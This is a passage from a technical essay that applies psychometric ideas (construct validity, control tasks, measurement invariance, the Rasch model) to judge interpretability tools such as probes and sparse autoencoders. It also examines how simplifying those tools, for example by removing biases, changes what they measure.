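| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores fit a network of expected relations | The latent fires, stays at zero and affects the output as predicted |
| Messick | Evidence supports a particular interpretation and use | The readings justify a stated conclusion, such as "this text is French" |
| Borsboom and colleagues | The attribute exists and causes the scores | The network has a French feature, and changing it changes the reading |

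Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for benchmarks. Borsboom's account requires a language model to have something like reasoning as an internal attribute, and Freiesleben finds the evidence for this fragmentary. Interpretability research has mostly identified mechanisms for specific concepts and operations, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Freiesleben objects that Messick's account concentrates on what people infer from a score and gives little help in defining the construct. He allows that the three accounts can complement each other.

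The causal account is easier to apply to interpretability tools than to benchmarks. Probes and SAEs usually target the narrow properties for which Freiesleben concedes some evidence. The equation that produces the reading from the activation is also known, so a researcher can change the activation and calculate exactly how the reading will change. Showing that the feature exists in the network is harder, and still requires the converging predictions that Cronbach and Meehl describe.

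Psychology offers a method for assessing construct validity, but not a strong record of applying it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Measuring too little or something else

Messick names two threats to construct validity and holds that both affect every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means a test misses part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also depend on something other than the construct. For example, a history test with long, difficult passages gives weak readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of history. A test whose questions contain accidental clues gives some people scores that are too high.

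Restricting a tool makes underrepresentation more likely. The Gemma latent for "s" covered only part of its apparent construct because it missed many tokens beginning with that letter. Making a tool more flexible increases the risk that it also measures something outside the construct. A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the network never learned it, and then the probe's accuracy partly measures its capacity to learn.

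Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Suppose a probe labels parts of speech by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag. This is a flaw if the construct is the grammar the network has inferred from context, but not if the construct is any information in the activation that helps predict the tag.

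### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "table" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

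They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe's selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points. They compared this probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. The MLP has a hidden layer between the activation and the answer, so it can compute nonlinear functions.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
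|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 restricts the probe by removing functions it could compute. This lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones, so the smaller probe's accuracy is better evidence about ELMo.

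The default MLP probe, which was large, often labelled "Systems" in a company name such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The default linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them. If so, the combined category came from the MLP, and ELMo may not have represented it.

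Attempts to limit a probe's complexity do not always work. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular method, but at a moderate setting it left the MLP's selectivity at 4.1. Simplicity may also have reduced accuracy on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. With settings chosen for selectivity, a simple bilinear probe reached 91.0% and an MLP with two hidden layers reached 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure. But the MLP also scored 6.7 points higher on the control task, so memorising may explain some of its advantage.

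Selectivity can change conclusions about the network too. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe also reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers had random weights, but its selectivity there was only 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training.

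These figures also show a weakness in the method, which is that control accuracy depends partly on how easily a layer lets a probe recognise words. The same probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone. A probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

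Hewitt and Liang's control therefore tests for only one shortcut. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network "genuinely encodes" the property, because the probe may have used a different shortcut.

Researchers can design a control to test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched, meaning copied into another run. Activations from earlier steps succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising which step an activation came from. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same step. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.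 The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Flexible maps on untrained networks

Methods that intervene on a network have the same problem. Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, and it works as follows:

- The researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that converts an activation into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates should hold one of the algorithm's variables.
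- The network processes one input, and the researcher replaces those coordinates with the ones from a second input.
- The researcher converts the result back into an activation and lets the network finish.

The score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between the network and the algorithm is unrestricted, any algorithm can be made to fit any network that meets five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as text is. Every layer must preserve all information about the input and be able to lead to every output. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Under these conditions, a perfect fit gives no information about which algorithm the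 network uses.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on held-out data. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the smallest of which never learn the task. At every size, nonlinear maps still fitted the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights.

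The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training to the end. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The linear maps therefore had discriminant evidence that the nonlinear map lacked, because their scores were lower when the model could not do the task.

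Restricting the map to linear functions may also hide variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps' scores fell substantially in the third layer, while nonlinear maps' scores stayed near their maximum. The variable might have disappeared by that layer, or the network might have encoded it nonlinearly. The nonlinear maps' high scores don't show which explanation is right, because the most complex map also scored above 80% on an untrained copy of the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

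Simplifying a tool can raise or lower its validity. A researcher can find out which has happened by comparing how far the score falls where the property is present and where it is absent. The simpler tool is the better measure if the score falls mainly where the property is absent, but it has lost part of the construct if the score falls mainly where the property is present. Untrained networks, random labels and synthetic data can all supply cases where a property is known to be absent.

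Researchers usually score SAEs by reconstruction error, but SAEs need the same check. If an SAE is less able than matching pursuit to exploit accidental overlaps between directions, it may reconstruct activations less well but identify features better.

### Whether networks have true features

Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct set of features for an SAE to discover. Psychologists had a similar dispute over factor analysis, which summarises many test scores with a few underlying dimensions. According to Cronbach and Meehl, some people regard these dimensions as real, which brings a heavy burden of proof. Others regard them as a convenient frame of reference and prefer whichever set supports the most inferences in the most direct way.

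If networks have true features, an SAE can be wrong about them even when it reconstructs every activation perfectly. An important objection is that more than one set of features may fit the data equally well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Proxy Presumption* for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent documents. They assume that the hidden factors are independent and follow identical normal distributions. Two such factors plotted against each other form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so unlabelled data can't show which pair of perpendicular axes is correct.

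Sparse features concentrate activations along particular axes rather than in a round cloud. If two independent features are each absent from 90% of activations, 81% of the points lie at zero, 18% lie on one of the two axes, and only 1% contain both features. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, almost every point away from zero would need two active latents instead of one. Sparsity can therefore favour one set of directions, and the proof by Li and colleagues does not cover this case. Choi and colleagues recovered sparse features almost perfectly from synthetic data, so recovery is possible when such features exist. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps provide some evidence from real networks, since they fitted well only after training had created structure for them to fit.

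The best evidence on the other side comes from SAEs trained on real models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the latents in a larger SAE captured information that a smaller one lacked. Latents in larger SAEs could also be broken down into combinations of latents from smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE's latents are the network's basic units, because changing the SAE's size changes what the units seem to be.

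Two SAEs could disagree even if true features exist, just as two faulty thermometers can disagree about a real temperature. But anyone who defends true features this way needs evidence about them that does not come from the SAEs.

If many decompositions serve equally well, validity has to be judged against a stated use. One SAE might have separate latents for dogs and cats, while another has a latent for pets and others for what distinguishes the two animals. The first would be better for removing only the concept of dogs, and the second for detecting any mention of pets. Neither set of latents has to match the features the network itself uses. This view is close to Messick's. Its weakness is that a latent can serve its purpose on the test data through a shortcut, such as firing on the word "vet", and then fail on other inputs. The stated use therefore has to specify the inputs on which the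 latent must work.

The two views lead to different conclusions about simplification when a full SAE and a simplified one learn incompatible latents from the same activations. If true features exist, at least one of the SAEs has missed or distorted some of them. If decompositions are only more or less useful, both SAEs may be valid for different purposes, and the simplification has changed what the tool measures without making the tool worse.

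### Stating the assumptions

Researchers who define a construct differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists studying aggressiveness, one of whom means open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test measures one of these may convince one psychologist that the test is valid and the other that it is not. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require anyone who proposes a test to state the theory behind it clearly enough for others to reject it.

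Lin and Liu make a similar demand of interpretability papers that draw causal conclusions. They want each paper to list its identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the evidence supports one causal explanation over its rivals. For SAEs, they name four:

- The SAE recovers the network's own feature directions instead of an arbitrary rotation of them.
- Its features cannot be divided into simpler ones.
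- Each feature corresponds to a single concept.
- The SAE captures every feature that affects the behaviour in question.

A paper should also test at least one assumption and explain how its conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as how interpretable the latents were, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not normally appear.

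The same kind of statement would be useful for a simplified tool. A researcher who trains a TopK SAE with k = 32 assumes that 32 latents are enough to describe any activation. They could test this by training the same SAE with a larger k and checking whether the latents they rely on still fire on the same inputs. If a feature appears only at the larger k, its absence from the original SAE is not evidence that the network lacks it.

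## Measurement invariance: when readings can be compared

Suppose a full SAE and a simplified one each have a latent that fires on French text. For the same sentence, the full SAE's latent reads 2.5 and the simplified one's reads 1.5. The simplified SAE may have picked up less of the feature, or it may just use a different scale. Psychometricians have a similar problem when two groups take the same test and score differently. The groups may differ in the property the test measures, or the test may work differently for each group.

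### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines a measurement-invariant test by an equation that he credits to Mellenbergh. In a common notation, it reads:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score (x remains the activation), ξ is the true amount of the property, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know someone's ξ, their group gives no further information about their likely score. Average scores can still differ between groups, because the groups may differ in ξ. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance makes scores comparable without making them equal.

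A test is invariant only with respect to particular groups. Meredith notes that a test might be invariant between men and women but not across groups defined by both sex and age. He also shows that the factor-analytic forms of invariance fail if a researcher forms the groups from the scores themselves. People chosen for high scores include some who were lucky, so the group's errors average above zero. The same thing would happen if a researcher compared two SAEs only on activations where the full SAE's latent fires. Noise would have pushed that latent's reading up on some of those activations, so the other SAE would look too weak.

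### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers usually test invariance with a factor model, in which the score on each test item depends linearly on the property:

X = τ + λξ + ε

The intercept τ is the expected score when ξ is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises for each unit of ξ (it is unrelated to the λ in the L1 penalty). The error ε averages zero.

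Suppose native English speakers and students still learning English take the same maths test. The loading is 2 for both groups, but τ is 10 for native speakers and 7 for learners, because the wording of the questions lowers learners' scores by three points whatever their ability. A native speaker and a learner who both have ξ = 5 have expected scores of 20 and 17. Anyone who compared the scores directly would underestimate the learner's ability by 1.5 units. But an extra unit of ability adds two points in both groups, so a researcher could still compare how ability varies with hours of practice.

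Leitgöb and colleagues describe four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the previous level. The maths test meets the conditions for metric invariance but not for scalar invariance.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items measure the property | nothing yet |
| Metric | also the loadings | how the property varies with other variables |
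| Scalar | also the intercepts | also group averages |
| Strict | also the error variances | the same as at the scalar level |

To find which level of invariance a test reaches, researchers first fit the model with separate parameters for each group. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and after that the intercepts as well, checking each time how much worse the model fits. A common rule is to accept a restriction if a standard index of fit falls by no more than about 0.01.

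Researchers can also study failures one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning if people with the same ξ but from different groups have different expected answers. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* distinguishes uniform differential functioning, which unequal intercepts produce, from the non-uniform kind, which unequal loadings produce. The constant three-point gap in the maths test is uniform, whereas a non-uniform gap depends on ξ. If the learners' loading were 1.5 instead of 2, the gap would grow from 3 points at ξ = 0 to 5.5 points at ξ = 5.

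Meredith found differences of this kind in the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. A model with three shared abilities fitted well only when he let some tests differ between the sexes in ways the abilities did not explain. He attributed the difference on a general-information test to the men's higher level of education. When he pooled the men and women, he needed a fourth factor to fit the data, and it was nearly impossible to interpret without knowing that it represented sex differences. An SAE trained on text from several sources might likewise learn a latent that reflects a difference between the sources.

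Survey data rarely satisfy full invariance. Many researchers settle for partial invariance, which lets some items differ as long as at least two have equal loadings and intercepts. Simulation results conflict on whether two are enough. Another approach assumes that differences between groups are small rather than exactly zero. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this works best when many small differences cancel out. It can give misleading results when a few differences are large, because it pulls them towards the average.

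Experiments support the idea that these tests detect changes in meaning. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) asked participants about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. Invariance failed badly when the analysis treated the two versions as one questionnaire. In two further experiments, some participants watched a video explaining the rules behind a type of visual puzzle. They then solved more puzzles than their intelligence would predict, and invariance failed again.

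### How much invariance a comparison needs

Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Leitgöb and colleagues observe that most applied studies do not test it, because unequal error variances do not bias comparisons of group averages. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for comparing constructs between groups. Meredith also favors it, because unequal error variances can make selection unfair. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores above 20, and two applicants from different groups both have an expected score of 18. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 4 in the other, the applicants' chances of admission are about 2% and 31%.

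A ReLU latent resembles the school because it fires only when its input passes a threshold. If two latents have the same average input when a feature is absent, the noisier one can still fire by mistake far more often. So error variance matters more for comparing when latents fire than for comparing their average inputs.

In *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026), even strict invariance is not enough for comparing individuals. Invariance fixes the expected score for a given ξ, but a psychologist knows the score and wants to infer ξ. Under scalar invariance, the expected amount of the property for someone with total score S is:

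E(ξ | S, g) = κ(1 − ω) + ωC

In this formula, κ is the group's average ξ, ω is the share of the group's score variance that reflects ξ, and C is the score converted to the scale of ξ. With ω = 0.8 and C = 3, the estimate is 2.4 in a group whose average is 0 and 2.8 in a group whose average is 2. Sočan applied the formula to a resilience questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. More educated people had a higher average but a lower ω (0.79 against 0.84). Below a score of about 33, the same score implied more resilience in a more educated person, while above that it implied less.

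Interpretability researchers also infer the feature from the reading. A weak reading from a noisy "French" latent is more likely to indicate French text on a website mostly in French than on one mostly in English, even if the latent works identically on both.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, question the value of invariance testing as a whole. Their objection concerns surveys that compare values between countries using rating scales with a fixed top and bottom. If nearly everyone in one country gives the highest possible answer, the items have little variation to share. The estimated factor loadings will then differ between countries even if people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. They also report that failing the invariance test did not affect how well their measure of values related to other variables. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025)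 likewise calls invariance rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models designed for ordered answer categories can deal with the ends of a scale. They also argue that relations with other variables can't replace invariance tests, because comparing those relations between countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. Welzel and colleagues treat the items as components that together make up the value, whereas the factor model treats them as effects of it. Meuleman and colleagues find too little argument for treating the items as components. They also give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

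Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) respond in *Against the Mainstream* that different group averages on a bounded scale are enough to produce non-invariance. If so, a failed test does not prove that the groups understand the questions differently. But the scores may still not be comparable, because a scale that squeezes high values together also understates the differences between them. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* offers a more useful approach, which is to reason about the causes of a failure and what they imply for the theory of the construct.

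### Invariance in AI research

Recent AI research mostly applies invariance to questionnaires given to language models. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that a personality test designed for people may not measure personality in a language model. A model's average scores can resemble human averages for trivial reasons. In one human sample, the averages for five personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a model answers 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Scoring reverses the second answer to 1, so the model averages 3. This is close to the human averages, even though the model's two answers contradict each other.

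*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) asks researchers to establish at least scalar invariance before they compare people's scores with a model's. For answers in ordered categories, the equivalent is threshold invariance, which concerns the points at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next. Lin adds that comparisons between models, or between versions of a model, may also need invariance tests.

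In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) use a weaker standard. They gave 20 language models scenarios that each had two defensible choices reflecting different cultural values. Changing the topic, the model's assigned role, the language or the randomness of its answers moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but largely preserved the models' ranking. A stable ranking shows which of two models leans further towards a value, but not by how much.

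All these studies treat the language model as the respondent and the questionnaire as the instrument. In interpretability, the instrument is the probe or SAE.

### Two instruments instead of two groups

The classical theory is about comparing groups that take the same test, whereas simplifying an SAE replaces the test and leaves the network unchanged. This makes the problem easier in one way, because both SAEs receive the same activation and so any feature in it has the same strength for both, even if that strength is unknown. The hard part is establishing that the two SAEs measure the same thing.

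Survey researchers also sometimes compare versions of an instrument. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats on the Assessment of Tobacco* tests whether a questionnaire on tobacco dependence is invariant across the two formats. A questionnaire can keep its items when it moves to the web, but a simplified SAE usually learns new latents.

Classical test theory has terms for how closely two instruments agree. It divides every score into a true score and an error, and thermometers can illustrate the main relations:

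- **Congeneric** measures have true scores that are linear functions of each other. Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers are congeneric, because a Fahrenheit reading is 32 plus 1.8 times the Celsius one.
- **Essentially tau-equivalent** measures share a unit but may differ by a constant, like Kelvin and Celsius thermometers.
- **Tau-equivalent** measures have identical true scores but may have different error variances, like two Celsius thermometers of different quality. ("Tau" here refers to the true score, not to the intercept τ.)
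- **Parallel** measures also have equal error variances, like two equally good Celsius thermometers.

Congeneric measures are good enough for many purposes, because anyone who knows the conversion can turn one reading into the other. But the conversion is hard to find when ξ is unknown. If ξ has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the covariance between two measures is the product of their loadings, λ₁λ₂. A covariance of 2 could come from loadings of 2 and 1, or of 1 and 2.

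A third measure resolves this, because λ₁² equals the covariance of measures 1 and 2 times the covariance of measures 1 and 3, divided by the covariance of measures 2 and 3. If these covariances are 2, 3 and 1.5, then λ₁² is 4 and the loadings are 2, 1 and 1.5. Questionnaires usually have several items for each property, but an SAE may have only one latent for a feature. A researcher comparing two SAEs could use a probe trained on labels as the third measure.

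The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for these tools. All three read the same activation, so interference from another feature may raise all their readings together. The calculation would then count part of the interference as the feature itself.

### Shortened questionnaires

Psychologists have long simplified their questionnaires by cutting questions. In *On the Sins of Short-Form Development* (2000), Smith, McCarthy and Anderson criticise the common assumptions that evidence for the full questionnaire's validity automatically applies to the short version, and that the short version needs less evidence of its own.

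They also warn against a comparison that makes a short form look better than it is. Researchers often give people the full questionnaire once, score a subset of the answers as the short form, and correlate the two scores. The shared answers contribute the same errors to both scores. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items, each with a loading of 1 and an error variance of 4, ξ has a variance of 1, and the short form keeps five items. The two forms correlate at 0.88 when scored from one sitting, but at 0.63 when people take them on separate occasions with independent errors.

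Similarly, if a researcher deletes a term from a trained SAE and continues training from the existing weights, the simplified SAE may agree with the original partly because it inherited the original's mistakes. Training both versions from new random weights removes that source of agreement.

A short form can also underrepresent the construct. A depression questionnaire that keeps only the items about sadness will miss people whose main symptom is poor sleep. The closest equivalent is an SAE with fewer latents. Removing a bias or tying the weights keeps the number of latents the same but limits how each one can respond, which is more like simplifying a questionnaire without dropping any questions.

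### The Rasch model

The Rasch model describes how likely a person is to answer a test question correctly. If ξ is the person's ability and d is the question's difficulty, then:

log-odds of a correct answer = ξ − d

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A more flexible model sets the log-odds to a(ξ − d), where the loading a can vary between questions. The Rasch model restricts this model by giving every question the same loading.

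Defenders of the Rasch model consider equal loadings part of what makes something a measurement. Two people with abilities of 2 and 1 differ by 1 in log-odds on every Rasch question, so the comparison does not depend on which question a researcher uses. With loadings of 1 and 2, they would differ by 1 on one question and by 2 on the other. Unequal loadings can also make the order of difficulty depend on ability. A question with a = 2 and d = 1 is harder than one with a = 1 and d = 0 for anyone with an ability below 2, and easier for anyone above it. A commentary by Rasch advocates, *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, approvingly quotes the view that science requires measurements made by different methods to be comparable. On this view, a question that does not fit the model is faulty, and the test designer should rewrite or remove it.

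Critics object that some questions distinguish between people better than others, and that ignoring this discards information. Suppose two questions in a linear model have loadings of 1 and 3, each with an error variance of 1. Dividing the squared signal by the error variance gives 8 for the plain sum and 10 when each question is weighted by its loading, so equal weights lose 20% of the precision. If the loadings are 1 and 1.5, the loss is only about 4%.

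The defence of the Rasch model applies only partly to interpretability. A test designer can replace questions that violate the constraint, but an interpretability researcher can't replace the network's features. The researcher can only discard latents that don't fit, which may leave some features with no latent. A constraint can still be worth having if it makes readings easier to compare and the features it excludes don't matter for the study.

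### From questionnaires to latents

If features are directions, the factor model describes a linear probe well. Suppose an activation contains two features, so that x = ξ₁f₁ + ξ₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are their directions and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are their strengths. A probe for the first feature then reads:

w·x + c = c + (w·f₁)ξ₁ + (w·f₂)ξ₂

If the two strengths are uncorrelated, the loading is w·f₁. The last term is interference from the second feature. The intercept is c plus this term's average, and the error is the term's variation around that average. The same calculation gives a latent's input before the nonlinear step, with the latent's biases in place of c.

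Two probes can have equal loadings and still behave differently. Let f₁ be (1, 0) and f₂ be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose neither probe has an intercept. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) reads exactly ξ₁, because the second feature cancels out. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads ξ₁ + 0.6ξ₂. Suppose the first feature is French, and the second occurs at strength 1 in half of all news articles and never in recipes. For equal amounts of French, the probe with weights (1, 0) will read 0.3 higher on average for news than for recipes. This is uniform differential item functioning, and it comes from a property the test was not meant to measure, which is the kind of source Meredith considered most likely.

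A comparison that used only recipes would find no difference between the two probes. A researcher therefore has to compare the versions on several kinds of input to find out whether a simplification has changed what the tool measures. If the simplified tool always reads half as high as the original, doubling its readings corrects them, but no single correction will work if news and recipes need different conversions.

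The levels of invariance correspond roughly to the following conditions on two tools:

| Level | Closest relation in classical test theory | Condition on the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | congeneric | the same features have counterparts in both |
| Metric | essentially tau-equivalent | readings rise at the same rate as the feature gets stronger |
| Scalar | tau-equivalent | readings also share a zero point |
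| Strict | parallel | readings are also equally noisy |

The correspondence is weaker for SAEs than for probes, because the nonlinear step sets most readings to zero. Suppose two ReLU latents have inputs of ξ − 0.5 and ξ − 1.5, which differ only in the intercept and have the same loading. When ξ is 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first latent reads 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, while the second reads 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Straight lines fitted to these readings have slopes of 0.85 and 0.5, so a standard invariance test could report unequal loadings even though the loadings are equal. Welzel and colleagues describe this effect, and here zero is the bottom of the scale. As Meuleman and colleagues' reply suggests, a model that includes the threshold can avoid the mistake. A researcher can also compare the inputs to the ReLU.

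Comparing inputs is less informative for TopK, where a latent with an input of 3 might read 3 on one activation and 0 on another, depending on the other latents' inputs. No fixed intercept or loading for that latent can describe the difference.

Before comparing any loadings, a researcher also has to decide which latents correspond. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and each item used in one place could be matched with the same item in the other. SAE latents can't be matched by position in this way, because the tenth latent of one SAE has no particular connection to the tenth latent of another. Researchers can pair the latents whose readings correlate most strongly, but then the strong correlation is partly a result of the selection. If readings are roughly normal and two latents are unrelated,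 their correlation over 100 activations will usually be within about 0.2 of zero, but the best of 10,000 unrelated candidates would reach nearly 0.4 by chance. Choosing the pairs on one set of activations and measuring their agreement on another removes this selection effect.

Feature splitting can also leave latents without a single counterpart. If the simplified SAE splits the full SAE's French latent into one for French news and one for French recipes, one-to-one matching will leave at least one of the two new latents unmatched. Sterner (2025), in *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance*, opens with an older requirement from factor analysis, that a test's weights on the underlying abilities should stay the same when the test is moved to a different battery. SAE latents often fail an equivalent requirement, as Leask and colleagues found with SAEs of different sizes. A missing counterpart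 is therefore weak evidence that a simplified SAE has lost a feature, unless the researcher has also checked combinations of its latents.

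## Removing biases

Simplifying a probe can remove its intercept, and simplifying an SAE can remove its encoder bias or its centring bias. A probe without an intercept gives the same sign to an activation and to every positive multiple of it. An SAE without an encoder bias can't set a separate firing threshold for each latent, so the boundary between active and inactive passes through the centring vector for every ReLU latent. An SAE without a centring bias has no constant to add in its decoder, so its latents have to reconstruct whatever part of the activation is the same on every input.

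If the decoder bias is removed, one latent can sometimes supply the missing constant. This is possible when the encoder and decoder are separate and the encoder bias remains. A latent with an encoder row of zeros and a positive bias gives the same reading on every input, and its decoder column supplies the constant. This uses up a latent, and it adds to the L1 penalty on every input or takes one of the k places in a TopK SAE. If both biases are removed, no latent can supply a constant. Doubling the activation then doubles every reading, so no latent can fire on strong inputs along a direction while ignoring weak ones.

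### The probe intercept

Suppose the activations of one class lie at 4 on an axis and those of another class lie at 6. A probe that subtracts 5 outputs −1 and 1. A probe with weight w and no intercept outputs 4w and 6w, which always have the same sign.

Real activations have many coordinates, and a probe without an intercept can use one that hardly varies in its place. If the first coordinate is 4 in one class and 6 in the other, and the second is always 10, the weights (1, −0.5) give 4 − 5 = −1 and 6 − 5 = 1. The probe is as accurate as it was with an intercept, but its direction is now (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the direction along which the classes differ.

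Using the wrong direction to edit activations can mislead a researcher. Deleting the correct direction, (1, 0), turns both classes into (0, 10), so nothing distinguishes them. Deleting the wrong one, (1, −0.5), leaves them at (4.8, 9.6) and (5.2, 10.4), which a probe with an intercept can still separate. The researcher might then conclude that the network stores the property in a second place.

The probe can also fail on new inputs. Suppose the second coordinate is 10 for recipes but 13 for news. A news article with a first coordinate of 6 then scores −0.5, so the probe puts it in the wrong class. This is another example of uniform differential item functioning.

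How much a probe uses such a substitute depends on its training. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a common design that penalises the squared length of the weight vector but not the intercept. In the example, using the constant coordinate raises the squared length from 1 to 1.25, which adds little to the penalty. If that coordinate were always 0.1 instead of 10, its weight would have to be −50 and the squared length would be 2,501. Training with the penalty would then favour a probe that makes some mistakes over one with such a large weight.

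Even a probe with an intercept can learn a direction contaminated by the mean activation. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict quantities such as how common a word is. When the average of the predicted quantity is large, the intercept can't reach it in a limited number of training steps, so the weights make up the difference by aligning with the mean activation. For example, if an activation coordinate is 10, one step of plain gradient descent changes the prediction 100 times as much through that coordinate's weight as through the intercept. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean activation from the activations and, for these tasks, the mean target value from the targets.

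A direction fitted without an intercept can be free of the shared offset if the method cancels it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) looks for directions that carry unwanted preferences in reward models, which score a language model's answers. It subtracts the mean activation of one class from that of the other and scales the result to length 1. In the example, (6, 10) − (4, 10) = (2, 0), so the constant coordinate cancels. The method then removes this direction from the activations, which requires no threshold.

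Averaging activations over a single class leaves in the offset that all activations share. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, a language model, over stories of one genre. Subtracting the mean activation over all training examples from that average gave a vector that promoted words much more relevant to the genre.

### The encoder bias

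The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows what an encoder bias is for. When one feature is present at strength 1, its own latent has an input of 1 and each of the two neighbouring latents has an input of 0.31, so all three fire if there is no bias. A bias of −0.31 stops the neighbours from firing but also lowers the correct latent's activation from 1 to 0.69.

Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, objected to giving one number both jobs. They argue that training needs negative biases to make latents selective, but that these biases harm the resulting code. One of their arguments concerns which inputs an autoencoder can rebuild exactly. Take a single tied latent that receives one number, x:

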